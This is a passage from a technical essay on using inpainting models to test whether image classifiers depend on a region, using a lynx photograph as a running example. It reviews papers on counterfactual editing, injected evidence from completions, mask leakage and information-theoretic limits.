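Agarwal and Nguyen disagreed with Chang and colleagues about which objective suits an inpainter. The supporting loss keeps a small part of the picture, typically on the object, and has the generator draw everything else, which the inpainter DeepFill hadn't been trained to do. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird in 50 photographs and had DeepFill draw the background, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. When they removed the bird and kept the background, the results looked realistic. They concluded that the deletion objective is the right one to combine with inpainting.

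If the generator copies bird parts such as these feathers into the background, the classifier gets evidence for the bird from pixels that FIDO counts as removed. The search can then keep fewer real pixels than the classifier would otherwise need, so some of FIDO's compactness may come from the generator. Chang and colleagues guessed that background texture would be easier for a generator to fit, but these pictures suggest otherwise, at least when the generator is given only a bird.

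Agarwal and Nguyen base their argument on MP2-G beating FIDO on all their accuracy measures, but this doesn't settle the dispute. MP2, which only blurs, also had a lower localisation error than FIDO (24.4% against 27.9%) and a lower deletion score. MP2-G and FIDO also differ in how they search and when they stop, as well as in their objective. A fair comparison would run FIDO with each of its two losses, using the same inpainter, and score both sets of maps. The 50 bird pictures also used clean outlines of whole birds, whereas FIDO's masks can keep scattered pieces of both object and background, which give the generator more information for filling in the rest.

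Both objections can be right, since deletion can succeed through meaningless changes and preservation can succeed through copied evidence, which are different errors. Both can affect the lynx test, because a good deal of the lynx stays in place, as in the preservation task, and the hole is compact and surrounded by context, as in the deletion task.

### Healthy tissue in mammograms

In medical images, the training data can prevent the inpainting model from restoring the evidence. Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, studied a classifier that separates mammograms with masses from healthy ones. They trained their inpainting network only on healthy scans. They then searched for the smallest deletion region, meaning the area that had to become healthy tissue to change the classifier's decision.

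Before using the network this way, they checked how its inpainting affected the classifier's performance. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen scan with a mass higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.89 on the 1,112 original test scans. It averaged 0.88 over ten runs when the network filled holes in the tissue of healthy scans, and was 0.83 when the network inpainted mass tissue.

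With the 0.88 as a control, we can see that the inpainting itself barely disturbs the classifier, so seams and odd textures should explain very little of the fall to 0.83. If the network had replaced every mass completely, and the classifier had relied on nothing else, the AUC would have dropped much further, to about 0.5. Either parts of the masses remained or the classifier also uses other differences between the two groups of scans. Major and colleagues don't report how much of each mass the holes covered, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

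Their final maps covered about 2% of the breast area and tended to follow the edges of the masses. This is plausible, since the outline of a mass distinguishes it from the surrounding tissue.

Testing invariance here would require a network trained on scans with masses. It could replace one mass with another of a different shape, which a network trained only on healthy tissue cannot do, and a radiologist could then check whether the classifier still detects the mass. Similarly, a generator trained only on lynxes would be well suited to drawing varied lynx faces, but it would draw a lynx whether or not one fit the context.

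### Removing, replacing and moving a seal

Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, studied a detector that finds harbour seals in drone images of Glacier Bay, Alaska. A detector marks objects with boxes instead of choosing one class for the whole picture, but the same logic applies. They took 44 images in which the detector had found seals with reasonable confidence and applied several kinds of change to them using Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that takes text instructions.

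When the researchers replaced the seals with ice or water, the detector found nothing in 36 of the 44 images (82%). They then asked for boats in place of the seals. Only 20 images contained a plausible boat, and the detector labelled half of those boats as seals. In the other 24, the seal was gone but no boat had appeared, so the attempted replacement had become a removal. When they pasted the original seals onto 15 new backgrounds each, including offices and deserts, the detector missed them in only 42 of 660 pictures.

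Removal shows that the detector depends on something in the region, since it didn't find seals in empty ice. The new backgrounds show that it seldom depends on the original context. The boats show that the features it relies on aren't specific to seals, which removal could not have revealed. A gallery of images with unchanged predictions would have included those ten boats as if they were alternative seals.

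Aghakishiyeva and colleagues didn't replace one seal with another, which would have been the direct counterpart of the lynx test. Their results for boats suggest that the detector would detect many different seals, but can't show whether it would miss an unusual one.

### Editing a region until the class changes

Since 2024, several methods have used diffusion and related models to produce counterfactuals by editing a chosen region until the classifier switches to a specified other class. Thakur and Fischmeister used a very similar set-up but collected predictions that stayed unchanged.

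In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) explain why changes should be confined to a fixed region. They show a counterfactual from an earlier method that turns a jay into a bulbul, another songbird. It changes the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody can tell which change altered the classifier's decision. If only the head is allowed to change, any difference in the decision must be due to the head.

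In the notation of the lynx test, they want to sample from

$$p\left(x \mid \text{top class of } x \text{ is } y,\ (1-B) \odot x = (1-B) \odot I\right),$$

that is, from natural images that match the photograph outside the region and that the classifier assigns to class $y$. Without the first condition, this is the distribution that ideal completions of the lynx photograph would come from, and the survival rate estimates how much of it the classifier labels as lynx. Among the 64 completions, any that came out as "cougar" would already be region-constrained counterfactuals, found by luck. Random draws can easily miss them when they are rare.

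Sobieski and colleagues search for fills that change the classifier's decision. Their method fills the region with noise and removes the noise in steps. At each step, it estimates the finished image, runs the classifier on that estimate, and uses the gradient to push the content towards the new class. To choose the region automatically, they compute a saliency map, divide the image into square cells, add up the importance in each cell, and keep the cells with the highest totals, up to a set share of the image. Summing over cells avoids the scattered specks that a threshold on single pixels would produce.

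With ResNet50 and a region covering 10% of the photograph, the edits changed the class between zebra and sorrel, a reddish-brown horse, in 94.7% of cases, and between cheetah and cougar and between Egyptian and Persian cats in 100%. When randomly assigned masks covering 10–20% of the photograph replaced the salient regions, the rates were still 87.6%, 96.6% and 96.9%, respectively.

The random masks limit what a successful edit can show. If almost any sizeable patch can be redrawn to change the class, then changing the class by redrawing a face isn't evidence that the face was especially important. Absolute invariance is also too strict a requirement, because for nearly every photograph, some content for the region will change the prediction. A survival rate can therefore only describe what happens with typical content. A classifier could keep the class for 63 of 64 random faces and still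 switch to cougar for a face designed to change its prediction.

Random completions estimate how often the class is lost, and a guided edit complements them by showing a change that causes the loss. If the edited lynx has a plain, pale muzzle and the completions still classified as lynx have dark ones, the muzzle is a good candidate for the feature the prediction depends on. Sobieski and colleagues let users paint their own regions for this purpose. In one photograph, giving either a cat's paws or its snout a tiger's colouring changed the prediction to tiger.

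Guided edits can't be counted towards a survival rate, because the classifier's output was used to generate them. They may also retain part of the original. Sobieski and colleagues usually start from a mixture of the original content and noise, which keeps the edit small. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does the same in its generator's compressed representation, starting from 60% original and 40% noise. A small edit is desirable in a counterfactual, but a completion for an invariance test should start from noise alone, because otherwise traces of the original face will remain.

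The size of the region also limits how much its content can vary. Sobieski and colleagues ran their method twice with different noise and compared the results by LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. The average difference was 0.06 to 0.07 for regions covering 10% of the picture and 0.13 to 0.14 for those covering 30%. Smaller boxes may therefore have produced more similar pictures, which could be another reason why more lynx completions passed as the box shrank.

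Some newer methods let the region change during editing. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, still fix it beforehand with a saliency method. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, argue that a fixed mask can't follow a change such as a developing smile, and found that it sometimes distorted the corner of the mouth. They recompute the region at every step from the classifier's gradients. Zeng and colleagues also let the region move, but at the end they copy the original pixels back everywhere outside it. Their edits changed a classifier's smile prediction in 99.6% of cases, and their method ran 2.5 times as fast as that of Guo and colleagues. A moving region makes edits look better, but it would be worse for measuring a survival rate, because the completions would no longer share the same context.

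An edit confined to one region can still change too much within it. *FiRe* (2026) reports that edits to a mouth could be stronger than necessary, and it stops editing as soon as the change is sufficient. The region also shouldn't be too large. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) describes a test that redraws the most salient parts of an image as the classifier's second-choice class. The test redraws at most half of the image, because beyond that Stable Diffusion often just adds a second object.

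Another approach specifies the attribute to change but not the region. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) uses text instructions to add features such as a beard to a portrait, and ranks the features by how much they change the classifier's score. For the lynx, one could apply such instructions within a fixed box, asking for a pale muzzle or rounder eyes. The survival rate would then be tied to a named property, which isn't possible with 64 random faces.

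*Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), the most recent of these studies, includes the kind of baseline that the lynx experiment lacked. It presents edits that change the verdict of deepfake detectors, classifiers that judge whether a picture of a face is genuine. Without a mask, the edits changed the verdict every time, but they spread so widely that they no longer showed what the detector had relied on. In the baseline, the guidance was switched off so that the generator only reconstructed the picture, and the verdict never changed. This rules out the reconstruction as the cause of the changed verdicts.

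## Can the completion itself supply the evidence?

Suppose ResNet50 recognises lynxes almost entirely by their faces and can rarely identify one from its coat alone. A box hides the face, the generator infers the animal from the coat and draws a new face to match, and ResNet50 predicts lynx again because of the new face. The survival rate is high, but this doesn't show that ResNet50 can recognise a lynx with an unusual face or with no visible face.

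A small formula shows how much this can matter. Let $q$ be the share of completions in which the generator draws features of the target class, $a$ the share of those that keep the class, and $b$ the share of the other completions that keep it. The survival rate is then

$$r = qa + (1-q)b = b + q(a-b).$$

The term $q(a-b)$ is the contribution of injected evidence. With $q = 0.6$, $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.2$, the survival rate is 65%, and 45 of those percentage points come from lynx features that the generator added. A generator that painted only rock would produce the same rate if the classifier kept the class for 65% of the pictures with rock in place of the face, so the survival rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

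The value of $q$ depends on the generator and the information available to it, which can be the surroundings, the visible part of the object, the outline of the hole or the class name.

### Drawing what the surroundings suggest

A picture often contains enough to identify something that isn't visible in it. *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026), which studied masking faces for privacy before a generative model edits the picture, measured what other models could still infer from the masked images. Masking made most attributes considerably harder to infer but didn't fully hide gender. The paper suggests that grey hair, skin texture and head shape, which often remain visible around the mask, can serve as indirect cues.

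Inpainting models learn to use such cues, which is a problem for people who want to erase objects. *SmartEraser* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which a user has marked a car on a road for removal. A model that sees only the surroundings may fill the gap with another car, because cars are common on roads. The feathers that Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter drew into the scenery around a bird probably have a similar cause.

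In *Aligned Stable Inpainting*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) list some of the cues that lead a model to redraw an erased object. Its shadow may still be on the ground, other objects of the same kind may be nearby, or the fine texture around the hole may contain traces of it. They also blame the usual training procedure, in which developers cut random holes in captioned photographs and train the model to restore what was there, even when a hole covers an entire object that the caption doesn't mention. The model can then learn to treat certain patterns in the starting noise as signs of an object, whatever the context.

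Wang and colleagues counted unwanted objects in a test collection of 2,000 pictures. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the prompt "background", human judges found 274 cases, and a stricter vision-language model found 675. With FLUX, a newer generator, the counts were 27 and 72. But an object counts as unwanted only if the visible context doesn't support it. A lynx's face on a lynx's neck is supported, so it wouldn't count, however much it helped the classifier. A generator could therefore score perfectly and still add evidence to every completion of the lynx photograph.

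Their remedy has the same weakness. They guide the generator with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to predict missing pixels with the smallest possible squared error. The best such prediction is the average of everything that could plausibly fill the hole, so it looks blurry. An object that occurs in only a few of the plausible versions fades away, while a face that occurs in nearly all of them remains. The guidance therefore suppresses arbitrary objects and keeps those that the context strongly implies, which are the ones that matter for the lynx test.

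### Completing what is partly hidden

The lynx with a box over its face looks like an animal standing behind something. In *Tuning-Free Amodal Segmentation via the Occlusion-Free Bias of Inpainting Models*, Lee, Benes and Yeh (2025) observed that diffusion inpainters tend to draw whole objects with nothing in front of them, and called this the occlusion-free bias. When a model adds a tree to a picture of a fence, it draws the tree in front of the fence, although the tree could equally well be behind it.

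They use the bias for amodal segmentation, the task of outlining an entire object, including parts hidden by something else. Their method uses an inpainter to fill in the area around the visible part, then outlines the object in the new picture. Across five datasets, its outlines had an average intersection over union of 71.0% with the correct ones. A method trained specifically for the task reached 65.7%, and SAM, a general segmentation model that does not infer hidden parts, reached 59.4%.

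Lee and colleagues also mix part of the input picture into every step, so this isn't quite a test of ordinary inpainting. On one of the datasets, COCO-A, they compare their method with a plain inpainter that leaves out the mixing. The plain inpainter scored 76.5%, between SAM's 66.6% and their own method's 82.7%, so the tendency to complete objects doesn't seem to depend on the mixing. The scores cover only outlines, though, so a head that scores well could still have a face that no classifier would recognise.

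Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Object-level Scene Deocclusion*, found inpainters much less dependable at this. In one example, a hockey stick hides part of a teddy bear. Stable Diffusion's inpainting model seemed unable to determine whether the missing area belonged to the bear or the stick, and it failed to complete the bear's hand. In another, they removed the objects in front of a bear, and the model drew a new bear instead of completing the original.

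Both fail to restore the hidden part of an object. The second still succeeds as a source of injected evidence, because a classifier trained on the class "teddy" can respond to a new bear just as well as to a completed one. The generator only needs to draw something of the right kind, without identifying which object the hole belongs to.

### The outline of the hole

If someone cuts a lynx out of a photograph along its edges, the hole has the shape of a lynx. In *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report that diffusion inpainters often fill such a hole with an object that fits its outline, sometimes the one the user erased. To counter this, they train a model to produce consistent results when the mask changes. One altered mask is a few pixels wider on every side. The other is either the smallest rectangle that encloses the original mask or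 the original combined with a random mask.

The training improved most of their measures of image quality. None of these measures counts how often the outline determined the content, so the evidence for this bias is mainly example pictures, and its strength is hard to judge. Wang and colleagues describe the same effect and recommend widening masks by five to twenty pixels.

Thakur and Fischmeister's rectangular box avoids most of the problem, but its position, size and proportions can still suggest an object. A long, low box in the middle of a river suggests a different object from a small square one. This mask leakage can also affect a classifier directly. If a seam or a flat colour shows where the box was, a classifier can in principle use the box's shape and position as evidence. A ResNet50 trained on pictures with visible masks has had the opportunity to learn this, unlike a standard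 one.

Saliency benchmarks can avoid mask leakage altogether. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) chooses which patches to delete independently of the image and its class, so the masks contain no information about the class. The lynx test can't do this because its box has to cover whatever the saliency map marks as important for the target class.

### Telling the generator the class

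Thakur and Fischmeister planned to use a class-conditional GAN, which they expected to need a smaller neighbourhood of pixels to rebuild the region. This is plausible, since a generator given the label "lynx" doesn't have to infer the class from the animal's coat.

But this pushes $q$ towards one. In the example above, the generator drew lynx features in 60% of completions, and the survival rate was 65%. If the label makes it draw them every time and nothing else changes, the survival rate rises to 95% with the same classifier and the same photograph. Bayes' rule gives the general relation for an ideal generator:

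$$p(\hat x \mid \text{context}, c) = p(\hat x \mid \text{context}) \cdot \frac{p(c \mid \text{context}, \hat x)}{p(c \mid \text{context})}.$$

The label multiplies the frequency of each completion by a factor that grows with how strongly it indicates class $c$. This shifts the completions away from ambiguous faces, which would be the hardest test for the classifier, and toward unmistakable ones.

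Conditioning the generator on the target class is most misleading when the original prediction was wrong. The target class is normally the classifier's own prediction. The network in Molnar's chapter, for example, labelled an octopus "eel", so a conditional generator would receive the label "eel" and might well draw part of an eel where the octopus had been. The classifier would then predict "eel" again, and the high survival rate would seem to support the mistake. An unconditional generator would be more likely to fill the hole with more octopus.

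A class-conditional generator is useful for measuring tolerance. If people have confirmed that the photograph shows a lynx, the survival rate over conditional completions estimates $a$, the share of lynx faces that the classifier accepts in this context. This measures tolerance better than $r$ does, but $a$ can't show whether the coat would have been enough, because every completion contains a lynx face.

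A text prompt has much the same effect as a label. Liu and colleagues give their generator the name of each object to reduce ambiguity, and when they apply it to new photographs, they get the names from GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. A user who types "a lynx" to get better-looking completions does the same thing by hand, perhaps without thinking of it as part of the experiment. (Prompting with the runner-up class turns the effect into a check.)

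A generator can also receive the class through a classifier's score. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, filled holes with no generative model at all. They used a ResNet-50 that had undergone robust training, which means that it learned to classify each picture correctly even after the most harmful small change to its pixels. Changing a picture to raise such a network's score for a class tends to add features that people recognise too, whereas with an ordinary network it mostly adds invisible noise. For a photograph $x$ with label $y$ and a box $B$, they searched for

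$$\arg\min_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}(x', y) + \lambda \left\lVert (x - x') \odot (1 - B) \right\rVert_2.$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the network is confident that $x'$ belongs to class $y$. The second term keeps the pixels outside the box close to their original values. The search needs the label, but Santurkar and colleagues point out that the classifier can usually predict it from the damaged picture. Many of their completions closely resemble the original picture.

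Using them in the lynx test would be close to circular, since the content is whatever makes a ResNet-50 most confident in "lynx". Testing a different classifier might not help much. Santurkar and colleagues generated whole images in a similar way and describe them as "essentially adversarial examples", which are known to transfer between networks.

Their scores fit this description. The Inception Score is higher for images that an Inception network classifies with confidence. Their images scored 259.0 on ImageNet, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. On Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better, they scored much worse, at 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. So the images were less realistic than BigGAN's, but a classifier labeled them with more confidence.

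### What the completion can't know

What a completion can add is strictly limited if the generator sees only the context and the mask. Let $C$ be the true class of the photograph, $K$ the context, $M$ the mask and $\hat X$ the completion. The generator computes $\hat X$ from $K$, $M$ and random noise $\varepsilon$ that is independent of the photograph.

The mutual information $I(C; K)$ is the amount by which knowing $K$ reduces the uncertainty about $C$, measured in bits. If there are two equally likely classes, the uncertainty is one bit, and a context that settles the matter provides the full bit. By the chain rule, the information in several things together is the information in the first plus whatever the next adds to it:

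$$I(C; K, M, \hat X) = I(C; K, M) + I(C; \hat X \mid K, M).$$

Once the context and the mask are known, the completion depends only on the noise. The noise is unrelated to the class, so the last term is zero. The completed picture consists of parts of $K$ and $\hat X$, so it can't contain more information about the class than the context and mask do.

This is a case of the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the subject, summarizes the lesson: "No amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data."

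Suppose a blurred, spotted coat is equally likely to belong to a lynx or a leopard. A good generator draws a lynx's face in half of the completions and a leopard's in the other half. Random noise determines which face appears in a particular completion, so if it is a lynx's, the probability that the real animal was a lynx is still 50%. But ResNet50 receives no indication that the face is invented and may give lynx a probability of 95%.

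The generator does use knowledge from its training, such as which coats go with which faces. This is general knowledge about lynxes, which an ideal observer of the context would already have.

The limit also restricts how often anyone can be right. For two equally likely classes, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, restate known bounds on the accuracy of the best possible classifier:

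$$\frac{1 + I}{2} \le \text{accuracy} \le H_2^{-1}(1 - I),$$

where $I$ is the information in bits and $H_2^{-1}$ is the inverse of the binary entropy function, taken between one half and one. If the context and mask together provide half a bit, the best possible classifier is right between 75% and about 89% of the time. No completion can raise its accuracy.

### Why a real classifier can still do better

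ResNet50 is far from the best possible classifier for a photograph with a hole in it. It was trained on intact photographs, so a grey box both removes features it uses and adds something unfamiliar. The completion replaces the box with a face, which ResNet50 can use. The inpainting model infers that face from hints in the coat that ResNet50 may be unable to use directly.

Similarly, an English translation of a Finnish letter adds no information about the writer's plans, but a reader who knows only English can learn far more from the translation than from the original.

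*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) develops a measure of information that accounts for the observer's abilities. Unlike ordinary mutual information, usable information can increase through computation, so the data processing inequality doesn't apply to it. This removes the apparent contradiction, because a completion can increase the information about the class that ResNet50 can use while leaving the total unchanged or even reducing it.

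A high survival rate may therefore show that the coat contained enough information to identify the animal and that the generator could use that information, but only if the generator had no other cues. It doesn't show that the classifier could identify the animal from the coat.

### Where the limit fails

The derivation fails if the erased pixels influence the completion. They would do so under one reading of the mask $R$ in the lynx experiment, and they do when a diffusion model starts from a mixture of noise and the original content. The same problem can arise with the mixing rule of Lee and colleagues, which combines 30% of the newly generated image with 70% of the input at each step. The rule does no harm in their task, because the hidden part of the object doesn't appear anywhere in the photograph. But if applied to the intact lynx photograph, it would carry the original face into every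 completion.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately give the generator the whole photograph, including the object to be erased, along with the mask, so that it can avoid drawing the object again. This is a sensible answer to the problem of the second car, but in an invariance test the supposed alternatives would depend on the face they were meant to replace.

The class label can also carry information about the face to the generator. The classifier predicted the target class from the intact photograph, including the face, so conditioning the generator on "lynx" passes on whatever the face contributed to that prediction, even if the generator receives none of the face's pixels.

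The mask also depends on the whole photograph, because it comes from the saliency map. The limit still holds because it accounts for the mask, but it is looser than it may seem. The completed picture could contain information about the class that was never in the surrounding pixels.

Selection is easier to overlook. The noise is independent of the class when the generator draws it, but no longer independent once someone discards every completion that the classifier didn't label as lynx. In the example with the blurred coat, half of the completions have a leopard's face. A gallery of only the completions labeled as lynx would show almost no leopards and would give the impression that the coat was enough to identify the animal.

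Finally, the generator may have been trained on the photograph and could reproduce some of the erased content it had memorized. Thakur and Fischmeister trained their small GAN on ImageNet's training images and describe the other photographs they tried as test images, so memorization is unlikely to have affected their results. The risk is more serious for generators trained on a large part of the web, because ImageNet's photographs also came from the web.

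### An experiment with half the pixels missing

Rong and colleagues measured how much the filling and the mask can each contribute in deletion tests of saliency methods, which are scored by how far accuracy falls. Some researchers run the original classifier on the altered pictures. Others first train a new classifier on them so that unfamiliar artefacts don't distort the result, but the new classifier can learn to use the mask.

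To analyse this, Rong and colleagues split the information that a filled picture $X'$ contains about the class into three terms:

$$I(X'; C) = \underbrace{I(C; X' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C; M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C; M \mid X')}_{\text{mitigator}}.$$

The feature information, which the test is supposed to measure, is what the filled picture adds for someone who already knows the mask. The mask information is what the mask reveals alone. The mitigator is what the mask would still add for someone who has the picture. The equation follows from applying the chain rule to the picture and mask together, once in each order.

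If the gaps are a flat, unmistakable colour, anyone can reconstruct the mask from the picture. The mask then adds no information beyond the picture, so the mitigator is zero and all of the mask information counts towards the result. If the filling hides the mask well, the mitigator is nearly as large as the mask information and almost cancels it.

Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must decide whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good saliency method marks the object, and the tester deletes it. A retrained classifier can still get every answer right from the position of the gap. The saliency method then gets a bad score, although it found the right pixels.

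The effect is large on real photographs too. Rong and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and trained a classifier on the masks alone, with no pixels from the photographs. With masks from one saliency method, the SmoothGrad variant of integrated gradients, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for the classifier trained on full photographs and 10% for guessing. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph and averages the results over several noisy copies.

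They then replaced the 50% of pixels that the method ranked as most relevant, using three kinds of filling. The first was a fixed value, the average colour of the dataset. The second, noisy linear filling, sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little random noise. The third came from a GAN designed to fill in missing data. The table shows accuracy in percent and includes their results for the SmoothGrad variant of Guided Backpropagation.

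| Filling | Integrated gradients, unchanged classifier | Integrated gradients, retrained | Guided Backpropagation, unchanged classifier | Guided Backpropagation, retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed value | 14.67 | 74.95 | 48.52 | 73.37 |
| Noisy linear | 45.63 | 67.52 | 64.82 | 70.47 |
| GAN | 66.55 | 70.72 | 69.64 | 72.85 |

With integrated gradients, the unchanged classifier's accuracy rose from 14.67% to 66.55% when the GAN filled the deleted half, although the surviving pixels were the same. A retrained classifier reached 74.95% on the pictures that gave 14.67%, so the deleted half had not contained nearly all of the evidence. Plenty of information about the class remained, partly in the mask, but the unchanged classifier couldn't use it. With the GAN's filling, it came within about four points of a retrained one.

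Linear filling accounts for 31 of the 52 points, even though it only produces smooth transitions and can't draw an ear or a wheel. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from removing the flat-coloured specks, not from injected evidence. Any injected evidence would contribute to the other 21 points, which the GAN added, although sharper textures may explain some of them. For Guided Backpropagation, linear filling added 16 points and the GAN another 5, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which pixels are missing.

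The retrained classifiers did best with the fixed value for both saliency methods, as expected from the information limit. A flat colour preserves both the context and the mask, and no filling that depends only on these two can contain more information. The GAN's pictures look far better than those with a flat colour, but a new classifier can learn slightly less from them.

When 90% of the pixels were missing, the GAN lost its advantage. For integrated gradients, the unchanged classifier scored 25.46% with the GAN's filling and 24.55% with the linear one, while the retrained classifiers still reached about 60% with either. The GAN could no longer decode the hints, which a generator must do to turn them into recognisable features.

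These figures shouldn't be applied to the lynx. CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32 pixels, and the deleted pixels are scattered, so many of them have surviving neighbours. Adjacent pixels are so similar (correlation 0.89) that the GAN can often recover values close to the originals. A box over a face leaves the pixels in its middle without surviving neighbours, so the generator has to invent the content. The effect of injected evidence could be larger or smaller there. Rong and colleagues also measured how often the classifier was right, whereas a survival rate measures how often it repeats its original answer.

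Rong and colleagues recommended linear filling because it takes less computation and because the GAN sometimes added "features" that weren't in the photograph, such as new patterns on a dog's body. Anyone testing invariance, though, would want those patterns. Rong and colleagues' concern about leakage has lasted. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes a leakage-aware evaluation among the tests of its saliency method.

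### When restored evidence is legitimate

One can reply that a completion that restores the evidence is acceptable. If a spotted coat nearly always comes with a lynx's face, then the hole should be filled with a lynx's face, and a classifier that responds to it has made no mistake.

The reply has a sound mathematical basis. If the generator draws completions with the frequencies they would have in reality, and the classifier's probabilities are correct, then

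$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat x \sim p(\hat x \mid \text{context})}\left[P(c \mid \text{context}, \hat x)\right] = P(c \mid \text{context}).$$

The average of the classifier's probabilities over all completions is exactly the probability that the context implies. With the blurred coat, the classifier might give lynx 95% for half of the completions and 5% for the other half. Either figure alone is too confident given what can be known about the animal, but their average, 50%, is correct.

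*Hide&Seek* (2026) makes a related argument for drawing replacement values from the true conditional distribution. The filled images then have the same distribution as real ones, so a classifier can't tell them apart, and the paper concludes that the mask can't leak information.

This holds if the choice of region doesn't depend on the erased content, but a saliency map usually does. Suppose half of all lynxes had a dark muzzle, the box covered the muzzle only when it was dark, and the generator replaced it with a dark or a pale one equally often. Only a quarter of the altered pictures would then show a dark muzzle, and the two distributions would no longer match. To avoid this, the generator would also have to account for what the box's position implies about the erased content.

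The averaging argument also fails for a simpler reason if the generator is biased. If it draws a lynx's face in 90% of the completions for the blurred coat, the average rises to 86%, although the context still implies only 50%. The faces in the lynx experiment came from a latent search, not random sampling, so they may not occur at their natural frequencies.

When these conditions hold, the reply supports Chang and colleagues' averaging over completions. For the lynx, the contribution of the actual face would be the difference between that average and the 62.15% for the intact photograph. The average still can't show whether ResNet50 could recognise the lynx from its coat alone.

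Testing whether the classifier tolerates different faces, by contrast, requires completions that show lynx faces. These completions inject evidence by design, and the result covers only the features that vary from one face to the next.

The generated faces may also be easier to classify than real ones. A generator that favours typical examples will seldom draw a lynx that is yawning, half in shadow or missing an ear. A classifier could accept nearly all the generated faces and still fail on many real lynxes.

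## How much does the choice of completion model matter?

Two generators can produce different survival rates for the same photograph, box and classifier, for instance if only one of them generates only typical lynx faces. The survival rate therefore depends on the generator as well as the classifier, and the qualities that make a generator good at photo editing aren't always the ones that matter for this test.

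### Why one best guess isn't enough

Running DeepFill-v1, the feed-forward inpainter that Agarwal and Nguyen used, 64 times on the lynx would give 64 identical faces. ResNet50 would classify them all the same way, so the survival rate could only be 0 or 100%. The Wilson interval would be meaningless because it assumes 64 independent draws, and there would be only one.

Suppose half of the faces that fit the coat have a dark muzzle and half a pale one, and ResNet50 predicts lynx only for the dark ones. The true survival rate is 50%. An inpainter that always draws the dark muzzle gives 100%, and one that always draws the pale muzzle gives 0%. A network trained only to minimise squared error draws the average of the two, a medium-grey muzzle that few lynxes have. If $f$ is the classifier's top class, then in general

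$$\mathbf{1}\left[f(\mathbb{E}[\hat x]) = c\right] \neq \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}[f(\hat x) = c]\right].$$

The left side is the result for the average face, and the right side is the survival rate. Training against a discriminator gives a sharper face, but the model still produces only one face.

This limitation doesn't always matter. Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa, a small feed-forward network with 27 million parameters, because LIME typically needs about 1,000 altered pictures per explanation. Each picture has its own mask, so one completion per mask is enough, whereas the lynx test needs many completions for one mask. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues ran LaMa with two random seeds when they compared inpainters, but LaMa has no random input, so the seed should make no difference. Shifting the mask by a few pixels would change the face a little, but that would mostly show how sensitive the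 network is to the mask's edge.

### How other generators vary the face

A latent search gets its variety from random starting codes, but it can only find faces that the GAN can generate. If the GAN never generates a lynx in profile, adding more starting codes won't produce one. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (Mangussi, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes GANs as fast and capable of high-quality images, but hard to train and often limited in the range of images they cover.

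A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which turns a picture into a probability distribution over codes, and a decoder, which turns a code back into a picture. It can fill a hole by encoding the damaged photograph, drawing several codes from the distribution and decoding each one. Mangussi and colleagues rate VAE outputs as typically more diverse than those of GANs, but lower in image quality. In the lynx test, if the filled-in face is blurry, the blur itself could make the classifier stop predicting lynx.

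Diffusion models produce good, varied completions, but they are slow. There are two common ways to make the completion fit its context. The first uses a model trained to generate whole pictures without any label or text. At every denoising step, the software replaces everything outside the hole with the photograph's own pixels, noised to the same level. The content of the hole may still clash with its surroundings, so RePaint repeatedly adds some noise back and removes it again.

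*LanPaint* (2025) aims to sample completions from the model's exact conditional distribution, given enough steps. This would be valuable for averaging over completions, which requires each kind of face to appear as often as it naturally would. However, the paper's comparison on 1,000 portraits measures how close the completions are to the originals, which doesn't establish that different faces appear at the right frequencies.

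These unlabelled models also struggle with the variety of ImageNet. *Denoising Diffusion with Progressive Posterior Sampling* (2026) attributes its failures partly to one model having to cover 1,000 categories, whereas a model of centred portraits covers only one. Its failed examples also had heavy noise on the known pixels, which the lynx photograph doesn't. The paper suggests giving the model a class label or a text prompt. *Diffusion Models with Double Guidance* (2025) tested labels on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a 128 × 128 hole in the centre, and its two methods that used the class beat one that didn't on all five measures. In the lynx test, though, a label or prompt that improves the picture would also inject evidence into it.

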